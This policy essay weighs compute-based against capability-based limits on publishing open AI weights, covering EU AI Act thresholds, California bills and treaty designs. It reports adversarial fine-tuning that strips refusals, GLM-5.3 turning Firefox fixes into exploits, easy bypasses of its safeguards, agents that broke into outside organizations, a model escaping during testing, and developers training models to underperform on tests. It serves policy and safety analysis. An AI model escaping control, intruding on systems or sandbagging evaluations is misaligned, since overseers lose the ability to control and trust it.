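Constantin (2026) argued in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the exemption rewards Meta's decision to publish Muse Spark Open and keep Muse Wonder closed. That is doubtful, because Muse Spark Open's license would probably disqualify it regardless of its training compute. Muse Glimmer is a better example. In any case, the exemption saves only some paperwork and the cost of a representative, so it is unlikely to decide whether a company like Meta publishes a model.

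### How the Commission counts computing

When applying the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts nearly all computing that contributed to the model's abilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. Practice attempts in reinforcement learning would presumably also count.

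A merged model's training compute also includes the compute used to train its component models and any base model they share. In the earlier example, the model combining ten firms' experts would total 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 threshold.

When counting training compute, developers may leave out failed experiments, safety testing, and the training of reward models and of any teacher used for distillation. DeepSeek could therefore probably exclude the training of the specialist models that it distilled into V4-Pro. The final stage of distillation would still count and could push V4-Pro over the threshold.

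Estimates of training compute need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.26 × 10^25.

Later training by the same developer adds to the original compute total, because the Commission treats everything after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Z.ai could not restart the count by giving it a new name.

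### When a modifier becomes responsible

The Act calls the party responsible for a model its provider. A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms this threshold and describes cases above it as exceptional. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or $2.3 million of rented H100 time. Turning V3 into R1 took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3, so another company could have done it without becoming R1's provider.

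If a company that modifies a model doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original took to train, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must meet all the extra duties for its version. For other models, its documentation duties cover only the modification.

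The one-third rule protects ordinary fine-tuning, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the compute originally used to train it. The Commission could still hold the modifier responsible, if it could identify them, because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, and the one-third threshold is only an indicator of that.

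Successive modifications create another gap. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total, 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the systemic-risk line, but the first company stayed below the line and the second added less than a third of the original compute. If the Commission compared each addition only with the model that the company had received, three companies in a row could each add just under a third, multiplying the total by almost 2.4, without any of them becoming the provider of a modified model. The Commission could still designate the resulting model as having systemic risk.

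### Duties that are hard to meet after publication

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. It must keep assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's life. These duties do not forbid open release, and the provider can do much of the work before release.

Tracking incidents is harder. If someone uses OpenAI's service to attack a company, OpenAI can search its records, but the developer of an open-weight model sees only the requests sent to its own service. It might follow the news and ask other hosts to report misuse, but it can't see a copy running on a criminal's computer. That copy may also have a new name and altered weights, and its user has no reason to report anything.

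The cybersecurity duty also fits published models badly. The Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, but nobody needs to steal parameters that are already public. Security still matters before release, when the developer may be testing the model or deciding whether to publish it.

According to a recital in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, early notification is especially important for planned open-source releases because compliance measures may be harder to carry out afterward. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but for published weights that would mostly mean removing official copies and discouraging European companies from using other copies. Nearly all the useful work therefore has to happen before publication, including tests of what the model could do after someone removed its safeguards.

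### Which developers have cooperated

Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They included Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere, all of which have published some weights. Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

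Refusing to sign the code is legal, but a company that refuses has to explain how it complies by other means and can expect more requests for information. The code doesn't directly affect whether a developer releases its models' weights. Mistral, which signed it, and Meta, which didn't, both released large open-weight models in October 2026.

There seems to be no reliable public list of which companies have notified the Commission. By the estimates above, Meta would have to notify it of Llama 3.1 405B, and Moonshot would probably have to notify it of Kimi K3. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025, so Meta has more time for Llama.

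The compute threshold doesn't seem to be why some companies have withheld models from Europe. Meta's licenses for Llama 4 and the versions of Llama 3.2 that could process images excluded companies based in the EU. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation, and its main dispute at the time was over using personal data for training. It placed no such restriction on Llama 3.1 405B, which was well above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Tencent has since dropped a similar restriction on its Hunyuan models.

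If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's release and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, the second company becomes the provider, which can shift legal responsibility to it. This protects a cautious developer but does little to keep the weights out of Europe.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is €3 billion for a company with €100 billion in turnover and €15 million for a start-up, which is almost as much as a training run at the systemic-risk threshold costs.

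The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission did not at first identify the recipients, and it had not written to every developer.

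The cases that have since become public concern agents built by closed-model companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient after their agents had broken into outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. In September a Commission spokesman had warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission has not yet tried any of these measures on a model with published weights.

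The office is also small, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They can question a few large companies in detail, but they could not track thousands of modified copies.

### California's two approaches

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, would have made the original developer responsible for many of those copies. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A fine-tuned copy would have remained a derivative of the original unless someone spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP on modifying it.

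The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled. The duty of care was a greater threat to open release. Before publishing a model, a developer would have had to consider what harm others might cause by modifying it for less than $10 million. Critics feared that no company would accept responsibility for changes it couldn't control. Supporters could reply that only the developer could prevent such harm.

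Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold but relies on disclosure. Developers above the threshold must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement or general duty to prevent harm from modified copies. No model in the table above reaches the threshold.

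### Whether a treaty needs a limit on release

A treaty that restricted training might not need a separate rule on release, depending mainly on its training threshold. The table uses the lowest and highest training thresholds in the draft regimes and, for the highest, adds a hypothetical release limit at the EU's threshold.

| Training threshold | No limit on release | Limit on release |
|---|---|---|
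| Low: 10^24 FLOP | Firms may publish every new model they can legally train | At 10^24: changes nothing for new models, but could keep older closed models private |
| High: 10^27 FLOP | Firms may publish models far larger than any open-weight model so far | At 10^25: firms may train and sell much larger models than they may publish |

If an excluded firm is banned from training models with more than 10^24 FLOP, a release limit at the same threshold would be redundant for its new models, because inspectors enforcing the ban would already have stopped any model too large to release. A second rule would add paperwork and another chance for disputes about how to count training compute.

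A rule on release would still matter for models trained before the agreement. Training GPT-4.5 took an estimated 380 times as much compute as the limit allows. Without a rule on release, OpenAI could publish the model's weights after the treaty took effect and give every excluded firm a better starting point than it could legally train itself. To prevent this, negotiators would need only to ban the new publication of old models above the limit, and to adopt the ban before companies rushed to publish them.

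A training threshold of 10^27 FLOP would hardly constrain today's open-weight developers. If governments created a joint project partly to keep dangerous abilities out of public hands, the threshold would not achieve that goal.

If a release limit of 10^25 FLOP were added, a firm could still train a closed model for about $2 billion but could publish only models that used up to about $20 million of compute. Companies would probably copy Meta's present policy of giving away a small model while selling a large one. Developers that depend on open release to attract customers would lose the most, while closed-model companies would barely be affected.

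Distillation would weaken the limit if the treaty used the Commission's way of counting compute. Suppose a firm uses 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train a closed model with 2 trillion active parameters on 80 trillion tokens. Generating 100 billion tokens of examples with that model takes another 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The firm then uses 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model with 30 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, including those examples, and publishes it. The published model would count as 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because the total includes generating the examples but not training the closed model. Including that training would prevent firms from avoiding the limit this way, but it would also forbid the release of small, fairly harmless distilled models.

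A treaty with a low threshold therefore needs at most a narrow rule for older models. If the threshold is high, negotiators must decide whether to restrict open release, because the treaty would otherwise permit nearly every model that open-weight developers could afford to train.

### Compute as the test for release

The best argument for a compute-based cap is that a firm knows before training whether it may release the model openly. Under a rule based on the finished model's behavior, it could spend $20 million on a model that it may not publish. With a fixed limit, it can choose the model's size and the amount of data to stay within the law, and it can promise investors or customers an open release.

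Regulators can also check a developer's compute figure by comparing an estimate from its chip records with one from the standard formula. For DeepSeek-V3, the two estimates agree well within the Commission's 30% margin. Published weights reveal the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens, which the formula also requires, so inspectors would still need the developer's records. But faking a consistent set of chip, power and data records is harder than training a model to do badly on a test.

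The weakness of a compute cap is that training compute doesn't measure what a model can do. A cap of 10^25 FLOP can block the weaker of two models and allow the stronger, as the comparison of Llama 3.1 405B with DeepSeek-V3 showed. The same cap might also have allowed V4-Pro, which did well on AISI's short hacking tasks.

The errors grow as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act came into force in August 2024 would have needed only 10^23 two years later. If the fall were threefold a year, it would have needed about 1.1 × 10^24. In either case, a developer could have published a model with that ability while staying well below the Act's threshold.

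Ordinary models are growing past the EU's compute threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed 10^25 FLOP within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the figure without a new law, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But the consolidated text in *Article 51* (European Commission) still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP on July 27, 2026.

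No single threshold would fix both problems. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would exempt every model in the table of licenses from the presumption, including any that had become dangerous. Lowering it to 10^24 would catch more efficient models but also many that are far behind the frontier. The EU can tolerate these mistakes because developers may contest the duties that come with crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below it. A treaty that banned publication of models above the same threshold would need a similar way to correct its errors. It could later permit a harmless model it had blocked, but only that kind of error could be corrected, because a dangerous model cannot be taken back once it is published.

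## Limiting open release by tested ability

A capability-based cap would allow or forbid publishing a model's weights based on what the model can do in tests, regardless of how much computing went into it. This would avoid the main fault of a compute-based cap, which can block a weak model and allow a stronger one. But regulators would have to choose the tests and decide how hard to try to make a model dangerous before calling it safe. The closest examples so far are developers' own release decisions. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for misuse before publishing it in August 2025. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a year later after a much shorter check, and outside researchers then found that it could attack a popular web browser.

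### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

An attacker can train an open-weight model further. For this reason, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that how reliably the finished model refuses dangerous requests, which developers have often reported, is the wrong test. Their team at OpenAI therefore made its own hostile versions of gpt-oss-120b, which it kept private. It first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut refusals to nearly zero while preserving the model's general abilities. It then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

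They had in mind an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. At the H100 price used earlier, $1 million buys about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a tenth of the estimated training compute of gpt-oss-120b, and almost five times what the MIRI draft would allow for post-training an existing model.

OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it had rated below "High". OpenAI rates a model High if its abilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, such a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1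 with a web browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Training the model on hacking barely helped. Both the original and the modified model scored below o3, and none of the three could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which a little extra training did not fix.

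The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that OpenAI considered in deciding to publish. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not done so. The second was whether publication would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

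The tests were serious but had gaps. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had used small training sets and simple scaffolds, and that an attacker might gain more by further pre-training on the biology text OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated them, which would make gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was.

### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox fixes

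Makers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw and exploit it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 did this for all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Anyone who visited the attacker's page could have had files stolen without clicking on anything.

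Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole Firefox study cost more than $100,000, including preparation. The researchers spent about as much attacking Google's Chrome and failed. They told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about a previously unknown flaw that the latest attacks used, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27.

Z.ai has not disclosed GLM-5.3's training compute, but the model's ancestry allows an estimate. Its predecessor GLM-5.2 builds on GLM-5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and the technical report *GLM-5* (2026) gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for that model's base. The standard formula gives

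6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training GLM-5.3's base model took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and later training added an unknown amount. If it added more than 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the model passed the EU's threshold of 10^25. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out the base model, while a limit of 10^27 would have allowed a training run more than a hundred times as large as the base model's.

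A low training limit would only delay models like GLM-5.3. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, such a model could be trained with less than 10^24 FLOP about ten months after GLM-5.3's release, around June 2027. If it falls threefold a year, that would be possible around May 2028. Ability testing could still block the model's open release after an unchanged training limit no longer did.

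### Whether a cap would have stopped GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for about two weeks of safety checks. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai compared the model with Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations. Whether GLM-5.3 was too dangerous to publish depends on the test used.

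| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws (Z.ai's figures) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks (Z.ai's figures) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0%; Kimi K3: 32.2% |
| Simulated attacks with several stages (Irregular) | 3 of 13 completed at least once | Irregular's best result for an open model |
| New Firefox versions (Ament and colleagues) | 6 of 6 | None |
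| Chrome (Ament and colleagues) | No success | None |

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports the result from Irregular, an AI security company. A rule against publishing any model as good as Mythos 5 would have blocked GLM-5.3 on the first test and allowed it on the second. Under OpenAI's question about whether a model advances the open frontier, GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench, 22 points higher than Kimi K3's, would have counted against release. A regulator with $100,000 to spend on testing one browser would have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether it chose Firefox or Chrome.

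A cap on the ability to build working attacks on widely used software would probably have stopped the release, if the testers had tried as hard as Ament and colleagues did. The testers couldn't have used the same Firefox versions, which came out after the weights, but they could have used older fixes. Anthropic ran a similar test on its closed Claude Mythos Preview, which built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. Cost is not an obstacle either, since $100,000 is less than 1% of what the GLM-5 base model would have cost to train at the H100 price used earlier.

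GLM-5.2 is a harder case. It scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and Z.ai more than doubled that score by post-training alone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai meant to make the model better at finding flaws and had not planned the large gain in exploiting them. If testers had been allowed as much further training as Z.ai used, they might have had to block GLM-5.2 as well. Z.ai's result also shows that OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, which fine-tuning hardly improved at hacking, doesn't apply to all models.

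### How a treaty could run the tests

Under a treaty, an excluded firm would give its finished weights to a testing body and wait for a decision before publishing them. Government institutes already do much of the necessary work. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before the planned release of its weights. But testing could take too long. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai had published it. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed closed models by 64 days when its weights came out, and a 22-day wait would have increased that gap by about a third, though a firm could sell access to its model while it waited.

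The testers would first remove the model's refusals, since any user could do the same. They would then need a fixed budget for further training. OpenAI's $1 million is a reasonable starting point for testing what rich criminals could do with the model, but too low for testing what a government with its own researchers could do. The testers should also use the best public scaffolds and let the model work for days, as the Firefox attackers could.

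Testers would also have to repeat failed attempts, because an attacker needs only one success. If independent attempts succeed 1% of the time, a hundred attempts would miss the ability 37% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 300 attempts, which would cost $300,000 at $1,000 each. Rare successes matter less when failure exposes the attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching public code, but probably not when trying to stay hidden on a live system.

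Setting the ability limit for open release is a political choice as much as a technical one. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. A limit based on complete attacks would have allowed Kimi K3's release, but one based on partial progress might have blocked it.

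A limit set only relative to models already published would rise as more capable models were released. For example, regulators might let each new model score up to 5 points more on ExploitBench than the best one already published. Ten releases could then take open-weight models from Kimi K3's 32.2% past Mythos 5's 78.0%, though no single release would look important. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and recommended judging absolute risk as well.

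A firm denied approval could appeal by asking a separate panel to repeat the tests. It could also submit a weaker version or apply again after defenders had fixed the flaws in question. Anyone who thought an approval was mistaken would have to object before the model was published, so the body would need to announce its decision and wait, perhaps for a month.

### A ban defined by ability

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American law that would restrict AI by ability instead of compute. Its definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind and pause advanced AI development until a new federal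 regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office.

The bill has not become law. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that it would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. Such a rule could apply to a model long before it matched people at most kinds of work. It is meant to apply early because a regulator that waited for superintelligence to appear in a test would be too late. But a broad list could ban models already in ordinary use, as Reason's title suggests.

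For open-weight developers, the most important part of the general definition is its inclusion of a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the banned level. This means a firm could not rely on refusals or on withholding a scaffold. How much the definition covers depends largely on the meaning of "easily". Fine-tuning that costs $20, as in the s1 experiment, surely qualifies, but it is much more doubtful that modification by OpenAI's million-dollar attacker would.

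The ban would cover development as well as release. A firm could break it by accident, because a model can gain skills nobody planned, as GLM-5.3 did.

### Evasion and conflicts of interest

A developer that wanted approval could train its model to do badly on the tests. Secret tests would make this harder, and testers might recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model themselves. A developer could also remove only the skills it expected the body to test. That would be welcome if the skills were gone, but a model might fail at familiar hacking exercises and still succeed at unfamiliar ones. Keeping the tests private and changing them regularly would help, but would also make the rule less predictable for honest firms.

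Test results also go out of date, because scaffolds improve and better ones could raise a published model above the ability limit it once tested below. Regulators could leave a safety margin, but nobody knows how large it should be, and a wide margin would block many harmless models.

In a world with a joint project, the most serious problem may be deciding who judges whether a model can be released. The project would have the best researchers, and testers could learn what to look for from its closed models. But it would also lose customers to every good open-weight model it approved. Today's companies already have this conflict of interest. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In an assessment for Anthropic, which sells a competing model, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got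 past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

A rival's finding can still be correct. Ament and colleagues, who do not sell a model, triggered no safeguards at any service they used, although they had described the work as a security exercise. But a treaty should not depend on the goodwill of a monopoly. It could give the decision on open release to a separate body that includes technical experts from non-member countries and lets the project advise but not vote. It could also require test scores to be published, with the details of dangerous tasks kept secret.

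### The case for publishing

Supporters of open release point out that the skills used in attacks are also used to prevent them. Z.ai argued that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need strong tools, and that a few closed companies should not control them. It also offered to check selected open-source projects for flaws. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to respond to the July attack, and its head, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*) that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organization, replied that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

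Both are right, but about different defenders. Mozilla can issue a fix in days, so it gains from a model that finds flaws early. A hospital that runs old software gains little from the discovery of a flaw if it can't install the fix. Ament and colleagues did not claim to know which side open-weight models help more overall.

Open release also helps outside researchers. With the weights, they can study a model's internal workings, train it in ways its developer would not allow, and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. The developer of a closed model can retire it or cut off a critic's account. Some safety research works without weights, and the Firefox study used paid online services. But Z.ai could not have ended that study by closing its own service as long as other companies hosted the model.

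AISI notes that open-weight models give users a dependable base that providers can't change. A country whose hospitals and ministries all rely on the joint project could lose service in an outage or a political dispute, and published models would give it a fallback. They would also limit what the project could charge and what it could forbid its customers to do. This check would be more valuable than it is today because the project would have a monopoly.

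This argument is strongest for models well below the frontier. A fallback model for office work doesn't need to be able to break into browsers, so a narrow cap on capabilities could preserve most of these benefits. Some critics think any such cap comes too late. Lawfare agrees with the view it attributes to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That is a good reason not to ban copies of existing models, but a weaker reason not to limit much stronger ones.

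### Filtering, tamper resistance and delay

A developer might pass the test by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models were substantially resistant to further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood. They lost no measurable ability in other subjects. However, they could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search engine.

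That attack takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the standard formula, or $25 of H100 time. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend 40,000 times as much, although finding enough suitable text might be harder than paying for the chips. Partial filtering seems less effective. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data was not reduced this way.

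Filtering training data is a poor way to keep a model from learning to hack. A model has to understand software flaws to repair them, and GLM-5.3 gained its hacking skill from practice in post-training rather than from text that Z.ai could have deleted.

Other researchers try to make a finished model resist retraining. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated attacks during training and adjusted the parameters so that the attacks made little progress. Their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed that such results can easily make a defense look more durable than it is. A testing body could credit a firm for using these methods only after attacking the safeguards itself.

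Delaying release is the simplest compromise. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that Z.ai was, as far as he knew, the first Chinese developer to publicly justify a delay on safety grounds. Its two-week delay was shorter than the time CAISI had needed just to assess the previous model. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave selected defenders nearly five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A joint project could provide a longer warning if excluded firms were further behind, but it would have to tell defenders what its private models could do.

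Even a long delay would not have prevented the Firefox attacks, because they started from fixes that Mozilla published after the weights were released. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but that is still longer than the 12 hours GLM-5.3 needed. In biology, defenders may need months to develop and distribute a vaccine, so the case for refusing release altogether is stronger if a model's tested ability exceeds the limit.
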